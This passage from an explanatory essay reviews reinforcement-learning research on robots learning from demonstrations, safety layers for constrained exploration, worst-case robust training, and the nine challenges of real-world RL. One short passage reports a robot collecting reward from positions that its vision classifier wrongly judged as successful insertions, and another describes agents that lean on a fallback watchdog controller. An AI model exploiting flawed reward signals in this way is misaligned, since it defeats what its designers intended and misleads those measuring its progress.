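The task was to insert a plug into a socket, where progress is harder to define than success. When Vecerik and colleagues rewarded the robot for getting closer to the goal, DDPG settled on the outside of the socket and never explored the opening. A more carefully designed reward can avoid this but takes a lot of tuning. With demonstrations, the robot could learn from a reward of 10 points for a complete insertion and nothing otherwise, because the data already contained examples of success.

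To record a demonstration, a person guided one arm by hand while a second arm, real or simulated, copied its movements. This kept the force of the person's hand out of the data. Each task had 100 demonstrations of about five seconds. In simulation, the robot inserted a peg, a computer hard drive, a flexible two-pronged clip and a cable. DDPGfD did better than plain DDPG on all four, even when DDPG had the hand-tuned reward, and usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. For the simulated clip, one demonstration was enough to learn the task. On a real arm, DDPGfD learned to insert a nylon clip faster than DDPG did. That result comes from only two runs, with the socket bolted in place and its position given to the robot. Vecerik and colleagues report no success rate.

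The follow-up has much better evidence from real robots. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) moved the socket by up to 2 to 4 cm between attempts, so the robot had to find it with a camera. The robot had to insert a round peg with half a millimetre of clearance in one task and a flexible clip in the other. Each attempt began with the plug already in the gripper, about 5 cm from the opening.

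In less than half an hour, the researchers gave 20 to 30 successful demonstrations and as many deliberate failures, such as inserting only one prong of the clip. The critic learned to tell successes from failures and to estimate how far along each step was in a successful attempt. The researchers also brought back pre-training and direct imitation. The imitation loss is the squared difference between the actor's action and the demonstrator's, and its weight shrinks as exp(−S/500), where S is the number of steps the robot has taken. At five steps a second, the weight falls to about 5% of its initial value after five minutes, so training relies mostly on imitation at first and on RL later.

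A second network classified camera images by whether the plug was in. In early experiments, the robot sometimes collected rewards for positions that the network misclassified as success. Vecerik and colleagues trained two such networks and gave the reward only when both were at least 88% confident.

After 20 minutes of robot movement, or roughly two hours including resets and computation, the robot inserted the peg in 97% of attempts and the clip in 77%. With five times as much training, its success rate on the clip rose to 98%. Behavioural cloning succeeded on the clip about 40% of the time with a moving socket and 80% with a fixed one. With the fixed socket, the robot trained with RL took 3.2 seconds per insertion, compared with 7.3 for the human demonstrator and 7.6 for behavioural cloning. These results are the clearest evidence in Hester's work that RL can improve on a demonstrator on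 a physical robot.

In simulation, removing the imitation loss hurt performance more than removing any other single addition. Pre-training without the extra losses made the agent worse than no pre-training, which is consistent with what Hester and colleagues had found on Atari. Vecerik and colleagues used a simulator to tune the approach's settings, although the abstract describes it as requiring no simulation. They also needed a carefully engineered controller to make the arm yield when it met resistance.

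### Demonstrations and RL since 2024

More recent systems apply this combination to harder tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a design close to that of DQfD and DDPGfD. They keep 20 to 30 demonstrations in a separate buffer, which supplies half of every training batch. A person watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong, and these corrections are added to the buffer. The robots learned to insert a memory card, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt, among other things. They succeeded in every evaluation trial, while cloning from a similar amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, although the belt took 6.

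The corrections make it hard to tell how much RL contributed, except in one task, where the robot had to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. The movement was too fast for anyone to correct, so the robot had only 30 demonstrations and its own practice to learn from. Cloning succeeded 8% of the time and RL 100%.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. A second network predicts how many steps remain until a task is complete. An action is labelled good in the training data if it leads to faster progress than this network predicted, and bad otherwise. The model learns from both kinds of action, and when the robot runs, the software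 prompts it for good ones. Failed attempts are therefore useful for training too, as in the insertion experiments.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number completed per hour by 50%. People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

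RL doesn't always improve on the demonstrations. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Adding 10,000 of its own attempts to the training data gave no improvement beyond noise, even with "good" and "bad" labels like those of Amin and colleagues. The researchers also tried to train a small network with RL to adjust the policy's movements, but this failed in all four runs.

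How a policy learns from demonstrations may affect how much RL can improve it later. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) compares ordinary cloning with a version meant to prepare a policy for RL. On a real robot that had to put a toy corncob in a pot, 100 practice attempts raised the success rate by 10% after ordinary cloning and by 30% after the modified version. A policy can also practise in simulation if a good simulator exists. In *ReinforceGen* (2025), ten human demonstrations and RL in a simulator gave a 70% success rate on real robots, 2.8 times that of the cloning baseline.

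Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, return to the problem that DQfD's margin loss was meant to solve, the arbitrary values of untried actions. They first clone a policy π from 50 to 100 demonstrations and run it for a few episodes to estimate V(s), the reward it can expect from each state. They then calculate its Q-values as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) + H(s)

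where H(s) measures how widely the cloned policy spreads its choices in state s. An action that the clone would rarely choose gets a low value. While the robot practises, a second policy learns by RL. At each step the robot compares the two policies' proposed actions and executes the one with the higher estimated value.

After one to two hours of practice, the robot inserted a peg in all 20 test trials, 1.4 times the clone's success rate. On a harder task, fitting a pipe, its success rate was 3.75 times the clone's. A rival method that starts with random Q-values matched the result on the peg, but failed every time when the researchers left the demonstrations out of its replay buffer. While the rival method was training on the peg, the arm twice pressed against the board hard enough to trigger a fault. This never happened with Dodeja and colleagues' own method, though it doesn't explicitly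 limit force either.

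## Safety constraints and the nine challenges of real-world reinforcement learning

The robot arm in the peg experiment pressed too hard against the board while it was still learning. *Safe exploration* means keeping within limits during learning as well as afterwards. Subtracting points for each violation can't achieve this alone, because the agent still has to break the limit several times before it learns to expect the penalty.

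Researchers usually describe such problems as constrained MDPs, which add costs and limits to the reward:

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵏ(π) ≤ Vₖ for k = 1, …, K

R(π) is the total reward that policy π collects, Cᵏ(π) is the k-th cost and Vₖ is its limit. For a cooling plant, one cost might be the number of minutes above a certain temperature. The designers can limit a task's total, discounted total or average cost, but each of these allows a high cost at one moment if costs are low enough during the rest of the run. The definition also covers only the final policy, not the ones the agent tries during training. In their 2019 paper on real-world RL, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point to several algorithms that exceed the limits during training and meet them only at the end.

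*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) set the stricter goal of keeping every cost within its limit at every step, from the start of learning. Hester was the fourth of its six authors.

### The safety layer

Their method adds a final step, the safety layer, between the agent's policy and the machine. It first needs a prediction of how an action will change each cost:

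c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current reading, a is the action, and g(s) is the sensitivity, or how much the reading rises for each unit of action in state s. A neural network with only ten hidden units computes g. It learns from recorded steps, which can come from any controller. This is useful because people and complicated software have often shared control of a plant, and nobody can write down the rule they followed.

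When the policy proposes an action μ, the layer looks for the closest action whose predicted cost is no higher than the limit C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic:

λ = max(0, (g · μ + c(s) − C) / (g · g))

a* = μ − λg

Suppose the current cost is 0.8, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the policy proposes an action of 1.0. The predicted cost is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. So λ is 0.3 / 0.5² = 1.2, and the layer cuts the action to 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The predicted cost is then 1.0. If the policy had proposed 0.2, the predicted cost would have been 0.9 and the layer would have left the action unchanged. With several actuators, the layer changes each one in proportion to its effect on the cost. With several limits, it calculates λ for each but applies only the correction with the largest λ.

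Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In the ball tasks, the agent steers a ball along a line or inside a cube towards a target that jumps every two seconds. In the spaceship tasks, it fires thrusters to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall or leaving the permitted region is a violation and ends the episode.

The agent was DDPG, the algorithm that Hester and others had adapted for inserting plugs. With the safety layer, it violated no constraints in any of ten runs on any of the four tasks. Without it, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. Dalal and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for coming near a boundary. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and many episodes still ended in violations at every width.

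The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing and restarting. In videos of the corridor task, the layer intervenes less often as training goes on, so the policy itself was learning to avoid the walls.

### How far the zero can be trusted

Dalal and colleagues counted violations in a test episode after each training episode, so their plots do not cover the training episodes. They state that the agent broke no limits during training either.

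The count also leaves out violations during data collection. To train the network that computes g, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and an episode could end in a violation. No plant owner would allow that, so on a real system logs would have to replace the random actions. When the researchers instead repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the costs more accurately, but the layer worked less well. They concluded that the data need to be exploratory, which real logs usually aren't. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, again including Hester, write that logs may cover very little of the state space and that safety violations in them are likely to be very rare. These gaps in the logs are probably the biggest obstacle to using the layer on a real plant.

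The assumption of linearity is milder than it sounds, because the prediction is linear only in the action, and the sensitivity can vary freely with the state. A greater weakness is that the formula ignores changes that happen whatever the agent does. With the thrusters off, it predicts that the spaceship will stay where it is, even if the ship is drifting towards a wall. Dalal and colleagues compensate by setting the layer's limit 0.05 units from each wall of a corridor one unit wide, so that it starts correcting actions a few steps early. This margin is enough only if the machine can stop within it. The car with the slow brake in Austin would need a wide margin, or a model that predicts more than one step ahead.

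The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose a ball heads into a corner at a speed of 1.0 in both directions, and the limits allow 0.5 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. The layer makes only the larger correction, to 0.4, so the ball can still cross the other limit. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble at corners, perhaps because the margin leaves time for a second correction at the next step. They suggest merging two limits into one, for example by using the distance to the nearer wall, but leave the case of many limits to future work. A cooling plant that must control both temperature and pressure could need several corrections at once.

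*Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Nachum, Faust and colleagues, 2020) applies Lyapunov functions, a control-theory tool for proving that a system stays within bounds, to constrained MDPs. It aims for policies that are "near-safe" both during training and at the end, a more modest goal than zero violations.

### Training for the worst case

A safety layer trained on one machine may fail on another, or on the same machine after a part wears out. Policies have this problem too. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, a paper Hester co-wrote, deal with it by training a policy for the worst of several possible machines. They change the target that the agent's Q-values learn from:

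target = r + γ · min over p in P of Q(s′, a′)

P is a set of possible dynamics, and each p in it predicts a different next state s′. For example, a cart may have to balance a pole whose exact length the engineers don't know. After each action, three simulators with different pole lengths calculate the next state. If those states have values of 8, 6 and 3, the agent learns from the lowest value, 3.

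This approach is the opposite of BOSS, the exploration method that uses the most optimistic of its models. A milder version averages over the set, much as TEXPLORE averages over its trees. But TEXPLORE learns its models from experience, while the researchers chose the simulators by hand in the main experiments here.

Mankowitz and colleagues used nine simulated control tasks and tested each agent on three variations it had not seen in training. The worst-case agent received more reward than the ordinary agent on all nine tasks. The averaging agent outperformed the ordinary agent on eight, but never outperformed the worst-case agent. On a simulated robot hand that had to rotate a cube, the advantage of worst-case training grew as the cube became smaller.

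The worst-case agent had trained on more varied data, which could have explained the result, so the researchers checked this on two of the tasks. They gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes, and it did no better. They also trained it on all three variations and averaged the errors, a common technique called domain randomisation, but it still did worse than the worst-case agent.

The method depends on a good choice of set. In one test, Mankowitz and colleagues trained an agent for pendulums 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long, then tested it at 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Its performance improved when they replaced the longest training pendulum with one closer to the test lengths. So engineers need a rough idea of what may change. The researchers also acknowledge that worst-case agents can be too cautious. In a later version of the paper, they built the set from models learned from recorded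 data, which could improve the results further and would reduce the need for simulators.

A policy trained for the worst case can earn a high reward in every variation and still violate a constraint. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) combined worst-case training with constraints, seeking policies that satisfy the constraints even when the dynamics change. Hester was not an author of that paper.

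### The nine challenges

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using RL on real systems. They say Hester and Stone had already set out four of these in the main TEXPLORE article.

| Challenge | Example | In the TEXPLORE article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Learning offline from fixed logs | Replacing an old controller, with only its records to learn from | No |
| 2. Learning on the real system from few samples | A drug therapy that takes months to show results | Yes |
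| 3. Many continuous states and actions | A cooling plant with many sensors and valves | Yes |
| 4. Safety constraints | A robot that must limit its contact forces | No |
| 5. Hidden or changing conditions | A pump that slowly loses efficiency | No |
| 6. Unclear or competing goals | A robot that should be fast but use little energy | No |
| 7. Explainable policies | Operators who want to know why a controller failed | No |
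| 8. Decisions in real time | A recommender that has milliseconds to respond | Yes |
| 9. Delays | A user who reacts weeks after a recommendation | Yes |

The third challenge is broader than anything TEXPLORE attempted, since a recommender system may have millions of actions.

Most of the five additions arise because a real system has an owner, who has logs, limits and goals, and wants explanations. In the 2020 follow-up, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that the list came from their own and their collaborators' experience applying RL to real systems. They also say that much of this work goes into defining the goal. Owners often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and once an agent improves one measure, they discover others they care about. Average performance can also hide failures on individual robots, which matters to a factory that needs its controller to work on every one.

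The 2019 paper proposes a measurement for most of the challenges. For safety, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each limit separately, in addition to the single total that Dalal and colleagues used. With only a total, one dangerous fall would count the same as one joint moving slightly too fast.

### Testing the challenges in simulation

For the follow-up, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a software suite that adds eight of the nine challenges to simulated control tasks. They left out explainability because it is hard to measure objectively. They tested two leading model-free agents, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each agent had 30,000 episodes per task, and the researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds.

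They first tested the challenges one at a time. Both agents coped better with late rewards than with late actions or observations. Rewards generally had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance fell sharply, although the humanoid was more sensitive. Learning from logs was harder. An offline version of D4PG failed on every task, while an algorithm designed to learn from logs performed decently on the walker and the four-legged robot but not on the other two tasks.

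They then combined several challenges. In the easy version, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors were noisy and had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step. The observations also included ten meaningless numbers, and the robot's body or joints varied slightly between episodes. The agents could handle each of these alone with little drop in performance. The table gives average scores for D4PG, then DMPO.

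| Combined challenges | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 860 / 859 | 983 / 978 | 999 / 998 | 934 / 788 |
| Easy | 482 / 464 | 514 / 474 | 788 / 568 | 103 / 1 |
| Medium | 175 / 156 | 75 / 65 | 268 / 180 | 1 / 1 |
| Hard | 108 / 138 | 60 / 63 | 281 / 145 | 1 / 1 |

Even the easy combination roughly halved the scores on the first two tasks and left the humanoid barely able to walk, if at all. Difficulties that are minor on their own clearly add up. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call their agents naive baselines, since neither was designed for these conditions. Giving the agent its recent actions as extra inputs, as TEXPLORE does to handle delays, might recover some of the loss.

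The combined test includes neither safety constraints nor competing goals, so its scores can't show whether an agent is safe. The researchers studied constraints separately. They set limits on such things as the cart's position and the force on the humanoid's head, and counted how often agents that ignored the limits broke them. They then rewarded the agents for a mixture of task success and limits respected:

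reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits respected

As α rose, the agents soon began to take the limits into account, but when α was too high they neglected the task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude that an agent should reason about constraints explicitly, and that adding them to the reward is a poor substitute. They did not test the safety layer on these tasks.

An agent that fails in simulation when its observations arrive three steps late is unlikely to manage a real plant with the same delay and other problems. Success in the suite is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose each disturbance and its range, and real systems can have faults that nobody thought to simulate. The researchers also specified the suite's safety limits precisely, but they warn that owners of real systems often take such limits for granted and never specify them. A simulated walker is a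 doubtful stand-in for a cooling plant, which is too complex to model properly. The follow-up doesn't compare scores in the suite with performance on a real machine.

The amount of practice is unrealistic too. Even at ten seconds per episode, 30,000 episodes would take almost three and a half days of continuous running, while the program on the real car in Austin learned within minutes.

### Hester's published views on safety

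Hester published his views on safety in papers with co-authors, so they cannot be attributed to him alone. In these papers, safety means preventing a machine from damaging itself or its surroundings, or a software system from failing its users. In the 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call safety fundamental to controlling physical systems, both during exploration and in normal operation, and add that in many applications it can matter much more than the reward.

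Many industrial systems have a simple, cautious fallback controller that takes over when the main controller nears a limit. The 2019 paper accepts that a fallback controller may exist but says that the learned policy should not rely on it. The follow-up explains that an agent that doesn't know about the limits may find solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". For example, a cooling agent could run a plant as hot as possible and depend on the fallback controller to step in every afternoon.

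Dalal and colleagues are more comfortable with a fallback. They assume one exists and present the safety layer partly as a way to make the fallback take over less often, because this cautious program is less efficient. The two positions are compatible if the fallback is a last resort. An agent could also come to depend on the safety layer itself, although the spaceship videos suggest that the agent needed the layer less over time.

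The papers differ more on how strict a limit should be. Dalal and colleagues write that an agent often must never violate its constraints. Both papers on the nine challenges also discuss budgeted MDPs, in which the agent learns a policy for each possible limit and the user chooses among them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think this suits the common case where an owner would accept small violations for much better performance.

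The two invited talks on Hester's web page, from 2009 and 2011, are about RL methods. No public talk or interview by him on AI risk or governance appears to be available.

### Which challenges have eased

Recent work on robots suggests that three of the challenges have eased. Robots can now learn from few samples and from existing data, at least where the data are demonstrations, and they can work directly from camera images.

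Progress on acting in real time is less clear, since V-JEPA 2, Meta's video-trained model, plans far more slowly than TEXPLORE did. Defining goals clearly also remains a problem, because Amin and colleagues still needed people to judge the robot's attempts.

This robot work seems to have made less progress on safety constraints than on the other challenges. In Luo and colleagues' system, a person corrected the robot, acting as the fallback controller. Dodeja and colleagues set no explicit limit on force.
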